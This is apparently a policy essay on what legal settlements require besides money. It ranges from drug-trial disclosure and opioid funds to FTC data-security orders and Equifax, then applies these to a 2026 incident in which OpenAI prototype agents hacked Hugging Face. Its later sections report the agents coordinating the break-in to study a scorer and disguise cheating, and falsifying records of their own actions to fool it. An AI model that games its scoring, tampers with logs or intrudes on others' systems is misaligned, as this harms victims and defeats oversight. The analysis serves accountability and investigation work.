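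The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013, after a fresh review of a large trial did not show the increased risk that Nissen and Wolski had found. Their finding was hard to settle partly because they had worked from summaries, which did not show when individual patients had their heart attacks. Paxil is an even better example of what summaries leave out. In 2015, 11 years after the settlement, Joanna Le Noury and colleagues re-analysed one of the disputed trials in teenagers using individual patient data, and concluded that the drug had worked no better than a placebo and had caused more harm.

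The settlement also did not make GlaxoSmithKline open with regulators. In 2012 the company pleaded guilty to failing to give the FDA some safety data about Avandia between 2001 and 2007, a period that includes the first years of the register. When a company is required to publish its data, someone needs to check whether any is missing.

Still, disclosure soon became a general rule. In 2007 Congress passed a law that requires companies to post summary results for many trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. Spitzer's case was only one of several pressures for the law, but it had shown that a large company could publish its results and stay in business.

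### Pooling the distributors' data

The three largest American drug distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), agreed in 2021 to pay up to $21 billion. They also agreed to set up an independent clearinghouse that would combine their data on opioid orders.

Before the clearinghouse, each distributor could see only its own sales. Suppose a small-town pharmacy legitimately needs 10,000 opioid pills a month but orders 10,000 from each of three distributors. No distributor would notice anything odd, but the clearinghouse would see all 30,000 pills and could alert the distributors and state regulators. Distributors must report suspicious orders and refuse to ship them.

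This is one of the few remedies that a single wrongdoer could not have provided. If McKesson alone had handed over its records, the pharmacy's order would still have looked normal. The federal Drug Enforcement Administration already collected sales records from all the distributors, but for years it shared little of them with the distributors.

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the clearinghouse, and its effect would be hard to isolate. By the time the distributors settled, opioid prescriptions had been falling for about a decade and illegally made fentanyl was causing most overdose deaths, so the clearinghouse would probably have saved far more lives if it had started in 2005.

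### Where the abatement money went

The states had learned from the tobacco settlement that money for a public problem can easily be spent elsewhere. The Master Settlement Agreement promised them about $206 billion over its first 25 years but did not restrict how they spent it. Legislatures used much of it to fill budget gaps. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, calculated that in fiscal year 2024 states would spend less than 3% of their settlement and tobacco tax revenue on preventing smoking or helping people quit.

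The American Legacy Foundation had no such freedom, since its purpose was to reduce smoking. In 2000 it began running its "truth" advertisements for teenagers. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared parts of the country where the advertisements ran more and less often, and estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. The places that saw more advertisements may have differed in other ways, but this is better evidence of effect than most in-kind remedies have. The settlement guaranteed the foundation's main funding for only five years, while the states' payments continue indefinitely.

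The opioid settlements put tighter limits on the states. The main national agreements list acceptable uses and require states to spend at least 85% of the money on tackling the epidemic. Some states went further. A 2022 Minnesota law dedicates all the opioid settlement money its attorney general wins to treatment, remediation and prevention, and 75% of it goes directly to cities and counties.

Local governments also have more influence than they had over the tobacco money. NAAG's *Teva Payment Flow* (2025) shows 70% of Teva's payments going to an abatement fund, 15% to a state fund and 15% to a fund for local governments. More than half of the abatement money is an "incentive" that depends on how many local governments join the settlement. This gave each state a strong reason to reach an agreement with its counties, many of which had brought their own lawsuits.

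The list of acceptable uses has a large gap because it does not stop counties from replacing their own spending with settlement money. It covers naloxone, addiction treatment, housing, scholarships for health workers and special high schools for students in recovery. According to a footnote, words such as "expand" and "provide" imply no preference for new programmes over existing ones. Unless state law prevents this, a county could therefore use settlement money for a clinic it already funds and spend the savings on roads. Its accounts would show all the settlement money going to treatment, even though it provided no more treatment than before.

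LAPPA's *Opioid Litigation Proceeds* (2025) found that it was fairly easy to establish how much money governments had received but harder to tell how they were spending it. This is partly because the national agreements generally require states to report only their spending on purposes other than opioid remediation. As of December 2023, 16 states had promised to report all their spending publicly and 15 had promised no public reporting, according to Medical Xpress (2023). An advocacy group in Ohio had sued the foundation that controls most of that state's money. NASHP, which tracks the states' decisions, noted more efforts to make spending public in 2024 and early 2025.

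KFF Health News, working with Johns Hopkins and the charity Shatterproof, searched public records to find out what governments had done with the roughly $6 billion they received in 2022 and 2023. Governments had spent or committed about a third and set aside another third. The researchers could not trace the rest.

A third is far better than the tobacco record, though the comparison somewhat favors the opioid settlements because the tobacco figure counts only prevention and help with quitting, while the opioid figure counts anything governments reported. Even so, the spending restrictions in the agreement itself seem to have made a large difference. The mistake was not also requiring governments to publish their spending.

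### Purdue without the Sacklers

Purdue's settlement includes nearly everything described above, and it also took the company away from its owners.

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits over OxyContin. In 2021 a judge approved a plan under which the Sackler family would contribute billions of dollars and no one could sue them over opioids, not even victims who had never agreed to the plan. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that bankruptcy law did not allow the plan to block lawsuits by people who had not agreed. Under the revised plan, creditors can keep their claims against the family if they accept a smaller payment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. The family also agreed to pay more than under the 2021 plan.

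The new plan took effect on 1 May 2026. *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, by Purdue's law firm Davis Polk, values it at about $7.4 billion in cash. The Sacklers will pay between $6.5 billion and $7 billion of this over 15 years. They had received about $10.7 billion from the company between 2008 and 2018, but said that nearly half went on taxes for the business. If so, they will nominally repay more than they kept, but the slow schedule reduces the real value of the payments, and the family had the use of the money in the meantime. Mulvihill reported that lawyers attributed the schedule to the need to sell other businesses, and that the judge in Purdue's criminal case replied that the family would "rather pay it from future money than pay it now".

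Purdue's guilty plea and its civil settlement with the federal government came with $8.3 billion in forfeitures, fines and penalties, but the government agreed to collect only $225 million so that more would be left for the other claimants.

Up to $865 million will go to individual victims, who can expect between about $8,000 and $16,000 each. No other major opioid settlement pays individuals. Some victims may get nothing because they can't find prescriptions from decades ago. One mother, Alexis Pluis, told the court she couldn't find the 23-year-old records showing a doctor had prescribed OxyContin to her son. The judge told Purdue's lawyers to provide other ways of proving harm.

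Purdue's business now belongs to Knoa Pharma, a new company owned by a non-profit foundation. Knoa has no duty to maximise profits and can't promote opioids, and an independent monitor checks that it sells them safely. It will sell overdose and addiction medicines at or below the cost of making them, according to 1stOncology's *Purdue Pharma dissolves in bankruptcy, names board of nonprofit successor* (2026). The Sacklers have no stake in Knoa, whereas Volkswagen kept its charging business.

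Some critics would have preferred to break Purdue up. BINJ's *Just Say Knoa* (2026) describes researchers who doubt that a business that helped start the epidemic can help manage it under a new name. Knoa's finances give this worry some support, since medicines sold at or below cost earn no profit and the company presumably still depends on its opioid sales. But closing the factory would not have reduced legitimate demand for painkillers. Other manufacturers would have met it, and most of them, unlike Knoa, operate for profit.

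It is too early to judge the results. Knoa Pharma (2026) appointed Michael Goettler as chief executive from 6 July, two months after it began operating. ElevenFlo's *Purdue Pharma* listed appeals in the bankruptcy case as still pending after the handover.

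## What have cybersecurity orders and settlements required besides money?

After most data breaches, nobody can make the hacker pay, so regulators and victims pursue the company that failed to keep the hacker out, which they can find and which usually has money. This makes cybersecurity law an awkward fit for the events of July 2026. Regulators and victims would normally pursue Hugging Face, but this time the intruder was a wealthy company's product. Still, regulators and claimants in breach cases have tried several remedies that resemble the ones Delangue wanted.

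### A typical order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, settles most of its data-security cases. In 2025, for example, it finalised an order against GoDaddy, which hosts websites much as Hugging Face hosts models, after several breaches at the company. The order required GoDaddy to set up a security programme and hire an independent assessor to review it.

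The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 5 June 2026 against Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools, contains much more detail. A hacker had logged in as an employee who had left more than three years earlier, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders*. The FTC alleged that the hacker reached the data of 10.1 million students, and that a contractor had warned Illuminate about its weaknesses almost two years before. Without admitting or denying this, Illuminate agreed to the following:

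- **Security programme.** Illuminate must scan its networks every four months, test them with simulated attacks every year, and cut off departing staff within 30 days. Staff must log in by a method that resists phishing, and codes sent by text message don't count.
- **Outside assessments.** An independent assessor, whom an FTC official must approve, reviews the programme after about six months and then every two years. The assessor can't rely mainly on what managers claim, and can't withhold documents from the FTC as confidential.
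- **Incident reports.** If Illuminate has to notify any American government body of another breach, it must send the FTC a report within 14 days, including the cause if known.
- **Deletion.** Illuminate must delete student data it doesn't need.

Illuminate pays nothing under this order, partly because the FTC has limited power to obtain money in such cases. Three states had separately collected $5.1 million from it in November 2025. The students get a safer database, if the order works, but no compensation. They may not learn much from the assessments, which go to the FTC and don't have to be published under the order.

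The order lasts ten years, which is short for the FTC. The agency's administrative orders had no time limit until the mid-1990s, when the agency adopted a default of 20 years, and Google, Meta, Snap, Uber and X are all under 20-year orders. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the length should depend on the offence and the risk of a repeat. Villafranco and deLorimier (2025), in *FTC Consumer Protection Orders*, argue for shorter orders partly because companies that violate an order generally do so in its first few years.

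The FTC can take much longer to act, however. Twitter, now X, came under an FTC order in 2011. From 2013 it targeted advertisements using phone numbers that people had given it for security, but the FTC did not bring a case until 2022, when a ten-year order would already have expired.

Hackers stole $186 million from users of Nomad, a service for moving digital assets, according to the FTC. A recent proposed order would require Nomad's owner to return any stolen assets it recovers to those users. That is restitution in the sense of restoring what people lost, but it doesn't cover assets that nobody recovers. The owner would also need a way to quickly pause any system that takes irreversible actions and starts behaving unexpectedly. This requirement would also suit AI agents.

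### Why the orders became so specific

The FTC used to write much vaguer orders. An employee at LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, exposing a file with the personal details of about 9,300 people. In 2016, the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information, but a federal appeals court struck the order down in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018).

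The judges considered what would happen if the FTC later accused LabMD of violating the order. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme included some measure that LabMD lacked, and LabMD's expert would disagree. Since the order didn't mention the measure, the judge could find a violation only by adding a new requirement. After a few such hearings, the judge would in effect be managing LabMD's security. A company that can be penalised for violating an order has to be able to tell beforehand what the order requires.

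The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's careless security was unfair to consumers, and objected only to the remedy. The FTC has since made its orders more specific. A judge can easily check, for example, whether Illuminate still sends login codes by text message.

The FTC's current inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic could eventually lead to an order against an AI developer. Such an order would face the same problem. "Take reasonable steps to contain your agents" is the sort of instruction that the LabMD court refused to enforce. OpenAI's own 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm would work much better, because a judge could check the time of the alert and the time of the pause.

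But a specific order may not prevent the next failure. If OpenAI had been under an order in June 2026 to test hacking skills only on machines with no direct connection to the internet, it would have complied, and the agents would still have got out through flaws that nobody knew about. The Illuminate order partly addresses this problem by requiring a new risk assessment every year and after each breach, and changes to the programme where necessary. Those duties are vaguer than the rule about text messages and would be harder to enforce. An AI order would probably need both specific and general terms, with an assessor who understood the systems well enough to say when the specific terms had become obsolete.

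### Equifax and the $125 that wasn't

The largest use of services in place of cash followed the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit reporting company. Hackers stole names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and other data belonging to about 147 million people. They got in through a flaw that Equifax had learned about in March but failed to fix, and Equifax didn't discover that it was still unfixed until July. The settlement that the FTC (2019) announced with other regulators was worth $575 million to $700 million, including $175 million for states and territories and a $100 million penalty.

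A related class action determined what consumers would get. The terms are in the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Order Granting Final Approval of Settlement* (2020). Equifax paid $380.5 million into a fund, with another $125 million available if people's out-of-pocket losses required it. Victims could claim:

- up to $20,000 for documented losses from the breach;
- $25 an hour for up to 20 hours spent dealing with it, from a pool of $38 million;
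- ten years of credit monitoring, which alerts people to suspicious activity in their credit files; or
- up to $125 in cash in place of the monitoring, from a pool of $31 million.

The $125 cash payment in the Equifax settlement was widely publicized, and millions of people claimed it within days. The $31 million available for these payments was enough to pay $125 to only 248,000 people, about one in 600 of those affected. Four million valid claims would have reduced each payment to $7.75. The FTC soon urged people to take the credit monitoring instead, and the official settlement website warned claimants that they might get only a small percentage of what they had asked for.

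Many people thought Equifax had tricked them. The judge blamed misleading press coverage and noted that the cash was only for people who already had credit monitoring. A better objection to the design is that the victims' choices didn't affect how much Equifax paid, because each extra claim for cash divided the same $31 million into smaller payments. Polinsky and Rubinfeld's defence of coupons depended on the more harmful company paying more. The choices also didn't measure how much people valued the monitoring, because nobody knew what the cash would be worth.

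By December 2019, more than 15 million people had filed claims, about 10% of those affected. About 3.3 million of them, or 2.2% of those affected, had asked for monitoring. The judge cited this number as evidence that the monitoring was valuable. That evidence seems weak, because the monitoring was free and nearly 98% of those entitled to it had not claimed it, even though an advertising campaign had reached most of them several times.

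The court estimated that the monitoring for those 3.3 million people had a retail value of about $6 billion, but it probably cost a tiny fraction of that to provide. Equifax agreed to pay extra if more than seven million people enrolled, and the court put the extra at $2 billion if all 147 million did. That is about $14 a person for the first four years of monitoring, which came from Experian, another credit reporting company. Four years at the retail price of $24.99 a month would cost about $1,200. Equifax provided the remaining six years itself. Some objectors had complained that the monitoring cost very little to provide, and the settlement's figures suggest they were right.

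Companies have another reason to offer breach victims free credit monitoring. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found in 2014 that those that did had one-sixth the odds of being sued.

Victims received little cash. Equifax's *Settlement Claims Administrator Sending Final Payments* puts the total for the cash alternative, out-of-pocket losses and lost time at about $70 million. The lawyers for the class received $77.5 million in fees. The judge considered this a reasonable share of the cash fund, at one fifth, and noted that it would be less than 1% of the settlement if the total included the monitoring at its retail price and Equifax's spending on its own security.

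### Paying yourself

A large part of the Equifax settlement was a requirement that the company spend at least $1 billion on security and related technology over five years, which the court counted as a benefit to the victims. Other settlements have included similar promises. When banks and credit unions sued Equifax, the *Financial Institution Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2020) proposed that Equifax pay them up to $5.5 million and spend at least $25 million on its own security.

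T-Mobile, a mobile phone company, has made such promises twice. In 2022, it settled a class action over a 2021 breach that affected about 76 million people. In 2024, it agreed to a consent decree with the telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), over that breach and several later ones.

| Settlement | Paid to others, $ million | Spent on its own security, $ million | Own security as a share of the total |
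|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, consumers (2020) | 380.5 | 1,000 | 72% |
| Equifax, banks and credit unions (proposed 2020) | 5.5 | 25 | 82% |
| T-Mobile, consumers (2022) | 350 | 150 | 30% |
| T-Mobile, FCC (2024) | 15.75 | 15.75 | 50% |

Suppose adequate security costs $20 million a year, and a company does without it for five years before hackers break in. If the company settles by promising to spend $20 million a year from then on, it keeps the $100 million it saved. Its competitors were paying for security all along, so the promise only brings the company up to their level and does nothing to deter companies from neglecting security.

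The requirement that Equifax spend $1 billion on security probably changed little. The FTC alleged that a federal rule already required the company to have a comprehensive security programme. Equifax also seems to have planned the spending before it settled. In March 2019, a few weeks before the parties signed their outline agreement, its chief executive told a Senate committee that it was investing an extra $1.25 billion in security and technology between 2018 and 2020. Equifax now puts the total at more than $1.5 billion.

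T-Mobile's 2022 settlement required the company to spend $150 million on data security beyond what it would otherwise have spent. That is the right baseline, but outsiders can hardly check it because the company sets its own budget. The FCC's decree counted required investments as half of the settlement, even though the FCC itself described them as overdue. That was a good reason to require the investments, but not to count them toward the settlement.

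Better security at Equifax does protect the people whose details it lost, because the company still holds data on most of them and they can't easily take their business elsewhere. The settlement also made that security enforceable, with an independent assessor and a judge who could punish violations. Enforceability is probably worth more than the $1 billion Equifax agreed to spend, because a company can spend $1 billion badly. OpenAI's promises to monitor its models more closely would be more valuable to outsiders if somebody could enforce them, and their dollar value wouldn't matter much. But such an order would benefit Hugging Face no more than any other company on the internet, so Hugging Face would still have a claim for its losses.

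### Do companies under orders have fewer breaches?

Nobody seems to have compared companies under FTC orders with similar companies without them. Such a study would be difficult because the FTC chooses companies with poor security, and because a company that has to report every incident may appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't.

Some companies have had breaches even after agreeing to improve their security. ChoicePoint, a data broker, agreed to a security programme in a 2006 settlement with the FTC. In 2008 it switched off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases and didn't notice for four months, during which a hacker reached the details of 13,750 people. T-Mobile agreed to its $150 million of extra security spending in July 2022, and that November somebody began taking data from 37 million of its accounts, though four months is too short to judge the spending.

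Outside assessments haven't always worked either. Megan Gray, a former FTC lawyer, examined them in 2018 and found that assessors often accepted managers' assertions. Facebook was under an FTC privacy order when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's assessor reviewed a later period, after Facebook had learned of the problem, and concluded that the company's privacy controls were working. The Illuminate order's rule against relying mainly on management addresses this weakness.

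Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found in 2014 that healthcare organisations which invested in security before a breach had fewer later failures than those which invested after one, and that investment did less good when made under external pressure. But the organisations that invested voluntarily may just have had better managers. Security work can also do harm. Sung Choi and colleagues reported in 2019 that, after a data breach, hospitals took up to 2.7 minutes longer to give heart patients an electrocardiogram, and the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack rose by up to 0.36 percentage points. They suspected that new security procedures were slowing staff down.

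The evidence for telling people what happened is somewhat better. Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that state laws requiring companies to notify victims had reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. The effect is modest, but notification is also fairly cheap.

### Microsoft's security logs

The closest precedent for giving data to victims comes from a break-in at Microsoft. In May 2023, hackers linked to China began reading email that Microsoft hosted for other organisations. They had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

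The State Department discovered the intrusion in June, before Microsoft did. The department's analysts had set up an alert that used a log of opened emails. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a premium licence, so a customer with a cheaper one could have suffered the same intrusion without any record of it.

Microsoft had been charging extra for the logs customers needed to detect the hack, which was hard to defend afterward. A week after disclosing the hack, it announced that customers on the standard tier would get detailed email logs and more than 30 other kinds of log data at no extra cost. It also doubled that tier's default log retention from 90 days to 180. Microsoft made these changes without a court order, but the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had been pressing for wider access to logs, and Microsoft didn't want to lose the US government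 as a customer. Federal agencies got the additional logs by February 2024, about seven months after the announcement.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, investigated the intrusion and concluded in an April 2024 report that it "was preventable and should never have occurred". The Board blamed a series of avoidable errors and a security culture that needed an overhaul. It recommended that every cloud provider include basic security logs at no extra charge.

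The Board also found that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. Microsoft had published a probable explanation in September 2023. In November, the company told the Board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it didn't correct it publicly until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Without an outside investigation, the wrong explanation might have stood for much longer.

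The logs worked well as a remedy. They cost Microsoft some revenue and storage, reached every business customer and not just the victims, and were useful for the exact problem that had come to light. But they record only what happens in a customer's own account. Delangue asked for something closer to Microsoft's internal records of how it lost the key. Microsoft showed those records to the Board but did not give them to its customers.

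The Board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation, as METR depended on OpenAI's. The Department of Homeland Security could also dismiss the Board's members, and did so in January 2025 while they were investigating another set of Chinese intrusions, into American telecoms companies.

### Deleting the model

The FTC has one remedy designed for AI, known as "algorithmic disgorgement" or "model deletion". Since 2019 it has required some companies that trained models on unlawfully obtained data to delete the models as well as the data, because deleting only the data would leave them with the models.

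The best-known cases are:

- **Cambridge Analytica (2019).** The consultancy had deceived Facebook users to get their data. The FTC ordered it to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it, although the company had already filed for bankruptcy.
- **Everalbum (2021).** This photo-storage company had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. It had to delete the resulting models, but by then it had released a newer one that, it said, used none of those pictures.
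- **WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022).** Its diet app for children had collected their data without proper parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and had to delete algorithms built on the data.
- **Rite Aid (2023).** The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters and had wrongly accused customers.

In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) worries that a deletion order can be far out of proportion to the wrong. The FTC's usual wording covers anything that originated "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule. A developer might spend $100 million training a model on a billion documents, 1,000 of which it had no right to use. The model would probably be just as good without those documents, so the developer gained almost nothing from them, but it would still have to delete the model. Ordinary disgorgement would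 take only what the developer gained from the wrong.

Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion was plausibly proportionate in the cases the FTC has brought so far. The danger is that private claimants will use the threat of deletion to turn small claims into ones that could destroy a company. Courts could avoid this by considering how culpable the developer was, who would suffer from the deletion, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough. This seems right, and courts could still order deletion against a company like Everalbum, whose models depended on its users' photos.

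Lee (2025) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that deletion often penalizes the wrong company. AI systems usually combine parts from several companies, so deleting one model can hurt businesses that did nothing wrong while having little effect on the company at fault. In the Rite Aid case, another company had supplied the facial recognition system. The order covered data Rite Aid had collected and models derived from that data, which, as Lee notes, may not include the model Rite Aid actually used. Lee also distinguishes cases like Everalbum's, where the wrong lay in how the company built its model, from proposals to delete models because of the harm they do in use.

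A break-in by an AI agent belongs with those proposals. Deleting OpenAI's research prototype would prevent it from attacking anyone again, but OpenAI had already shut it down. Other models could behave the same way if OpenAI trained them with the same rewards for cheating. Deletion would also destroy evidence, since researchers may want to rerun the prototype to learn why some of its agents declined to take part in the attack and others carried on.

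Deleting a model would also return nothing to Hugging Face, whose engineers would still have lost their weekend and whose private code would still have been copied. Deletion would help if OpenAI had trained the model on that code, but nothing suggests that it did. Hugging Face had more use for the deletion of the public web links where the agents had left its data.

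## Should a developer release the forensic record of what its system did?

Delangue demanded the agents' traces, but he does not seem to have wanted everything published. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 August that he had asked OpenAI for redacted traces. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who should see which parts of the record, how soon, and who decides what to remove.

### What each part is good for

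The main parts of a forensic record do different jobs:

- The list of stolen credentials and copied files helps the victim clean up. OpenAI's records show, for example, that agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a change that nobody accepted. A company needs to know that before it next releases software.
- Network logs, and the accounts the agents used, can reveal other victims. OpenAI found the agents' storage account on another company's service by analysing a file they had left there.
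- The engineers' instructions, the test settings and the staff's responses to alarms help to establish the cause.
- The agents' commands, with the results, show defenders which flaws to fix and which alarms would have worked.
- The agents' written reasoning and their messages to one another are mainly useful for research into why they behaved as they did.

The victim needs the part of the record that concerns it before anyone else does. Hugging Face had to announce the attack without knowing who was behind it. Cameron points out in *The five-day gap* that a company in this position may have to decide what to tell customers, insurers and regulators before it knows whether the intruder was a criminal, a foreign state or a laboratory running a test. The developer has the facts that would settle this, but the victim's legal deadlines may pass before the developer shares them.

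Establishing the cause takes longer, but a small part of the record can answer much of the question. Delangue wanted to know whether the engineers' instructions were to blame. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's technical report left out the prompt that its researchers had given the agents. METR had asked about the prompt. In it, the researchers told each agent to use only one specified flaw in its target and warned that it would fail the task if it did anything else. So nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the agents received requests from one another and may have treated those as instructions.

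Even a partial account can prompt other companies to check their own records. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic found its three break-ins while investigating itself in response to the Hugging Face incident.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI first invited METR and Redwood Research for two days, but the three investigators spent six days at its offices, in visits on 29–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in their drafts that the data was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI searched more broadly, for any agent that had used the main message board, and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. They received this nearly complete data a month after the attack ended and 11 days before they published.

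The other terms were as follows:

- **Dates.** OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later.
- **Questions.** The two sides agreed on seven, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope, as were OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing them.
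- **Redactions.** The investigators could describe their terms in general, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't public. It allowed them 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100. They had to paraphrase the rest.
- **The model.** They could not run the research prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
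- **Money.** They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they used about $400,000 worth.

One term worth copying allowed the investigators to publish a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They stated that it had not, apart from cuts they marked in the text. Readers still can't see what was removed, but they have an assessment of its importance from investigators who saw it.

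The volume of data was itself a problem. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A transcript of one million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. At that length, one person would need more than 30 working years to read all 1,300.

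The investigators therefore relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR reports that they made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

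### What they found

In July, OpenAI said the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. But the investigators later concluded that within hours of discovering one another, the agents had already found a way to produce answers. They found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. This affects what a developer should do next, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the main reason for the break-in.

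The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 active on the board while the attack was accelerating, more than 90% joined quickly, so refusals like those in OpenAI's published extracts were uncommon.

At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests intended to fool the scorer, not people, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to spot. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, and none recorded the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. A duty to release the record will therefore achieve less than it should unless developers also have to keep a complete one where their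 agents can't alter it.

### An earlier warning

The terms of the investigation excluded what the agents did in May, so the investigators could not have discovered it. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found some of it in September. OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts by 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report.

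Pixel Magazine's *Agentes da OpenAI sondaram a Hugging Face em maio, dizem investigadores* (2026) reports that two outside experts reviewed the evidence, Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne and Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale Collective. The activity in May looked like an attempt to map Hugging Face's network for ways in. Nobody found evidence that it led to a breach or was part of the July attack.

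OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of 13 May in its August report, and that it had privately told Hugging Face about the related activity that Wiedermann-Moeller found. The first claim is only partly convincing, because the August report covers that date but doesn't mention the unusual files, as Erard (2026) found in *El hackeo a Hugging Face por los agentes rebeldes de OpenAI*.

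Wiedermann-Moeller believes OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed the behaviour in May. That is possible, but OpenAI noticed several later warnings and kept testing, so an earlier one might not have changed much.

OpenAI may have missed the files among so many records, so the omission doesn't show that it was hiding anything. It also seems to have missed its agents' activity at RubyGems, which distributes open-source software. According to 凤凰网's *再添新线索* (2026), OpenAI's staff realised that their own agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective found the activity. Letting more people search the records would help whether OpenAI was concealing things or overlooking them.

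### Many readers or deep access

Delangue's case for release depends on this point. His "radical transparency", which TechSpot contrasts with relying on a company's summary, would let people look for things OpenAI hadn't thought to look for. The outsiders who recovered the attack code in September, and those who found the May activity, did this with the fragments they could get.

METR wants fewer people to have much deeper access. It had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents at major developers acted against their users' intentions, and it argues that independent researchers should lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out the access this would require. OpenAI provided some of it:

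| Access METR considers necessary | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | Slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing, as training was out of scope |
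| Removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes (helpful but not essential) | Nothing, as training was out of scope |

The last two rows matter because a transcript shows what an agent did and what it wrote about its reasons, but not how training produced that behaviour. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to rewards for cheating. To confirm this, an outsider would need the training data and the prototype. OpenAI's report, which CyberScoop quotes, also claims that models can become more than 100 times less inclined to compromise infrastructure when they run with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. An outsider would need the same materials to test that claim, even if OpenAI published every transcript from July.

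The two proposals complement each other fairly well. An investigation inside the company can explain the cause, and a wider release can reveal what the investigators missed or the company excluded. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a quicker one first to establish the basic facts.

### Attackers, secrets and competitors

A published record of a successful attack can teach other people to attack. Delaying publication reduces this risk, because a flaw is much less useful to attackers once the software's maker has released a fix and customers have installed it. But human attackers could still copy the way hundreds of agents organised themselves. Published transcripts would probably also end up in the training data of later models, which might learn the same habits. These are good reasons to keep the full transcripts off the public internet, but weaker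 reasons to keep them from people who defend computer systems, especially as attackers may already have the attack code that the agents left in public links.

The record also contains whatever the agents stole, including passwords, internal messages and users' private data. The victim can best recognise its own secrets, so it should check the material before anyone else sees it. But it should not have the final decision on what to remove, because it could also remove evidence of its own carelessness. Somebody independent should resolve disagreements.

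OpenAI's trade secrets are a serious reason not to publish the transcripts. At one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would give competitors 1.3 billion tokens of an unreleased model's reasoning and actions, which they could use to train their own models. That would be a large and rather arbitrary penalty. Letting outsiders read the transcripts at OpenAI's offices seems to avoid this problem, since three people did so with no sign that trade secrets leaked.

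The greater worry is that OpenAI decides what counts as a secret. One passage it removed from the investigators' report concerned how it had trained and used the prototype, which bears closely on the question of cause. OpenAI may have had a good commercial reason, but a company with an interest in the outcome shouldn't be the only judge of what the public needs to know.

### Lawsuits and the Capital One report

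A developer's lawyers will worry that anything it releases will help people sue it. American courts let companies withhold some documents they prepare because of a lawsuit, but this protection is narrower than many companies hope.

In 2019 a hacker took data on about 106 million people from Capital One, an American bank. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant, a security company, to investigate such incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work, but the report would go to the lawyers. Customers sued and asked for the report. In May 2020 a federal judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand it over, because the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even if nobody had sued. Capital One had also given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and its auditor. A second judge upheld the decision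 in June.

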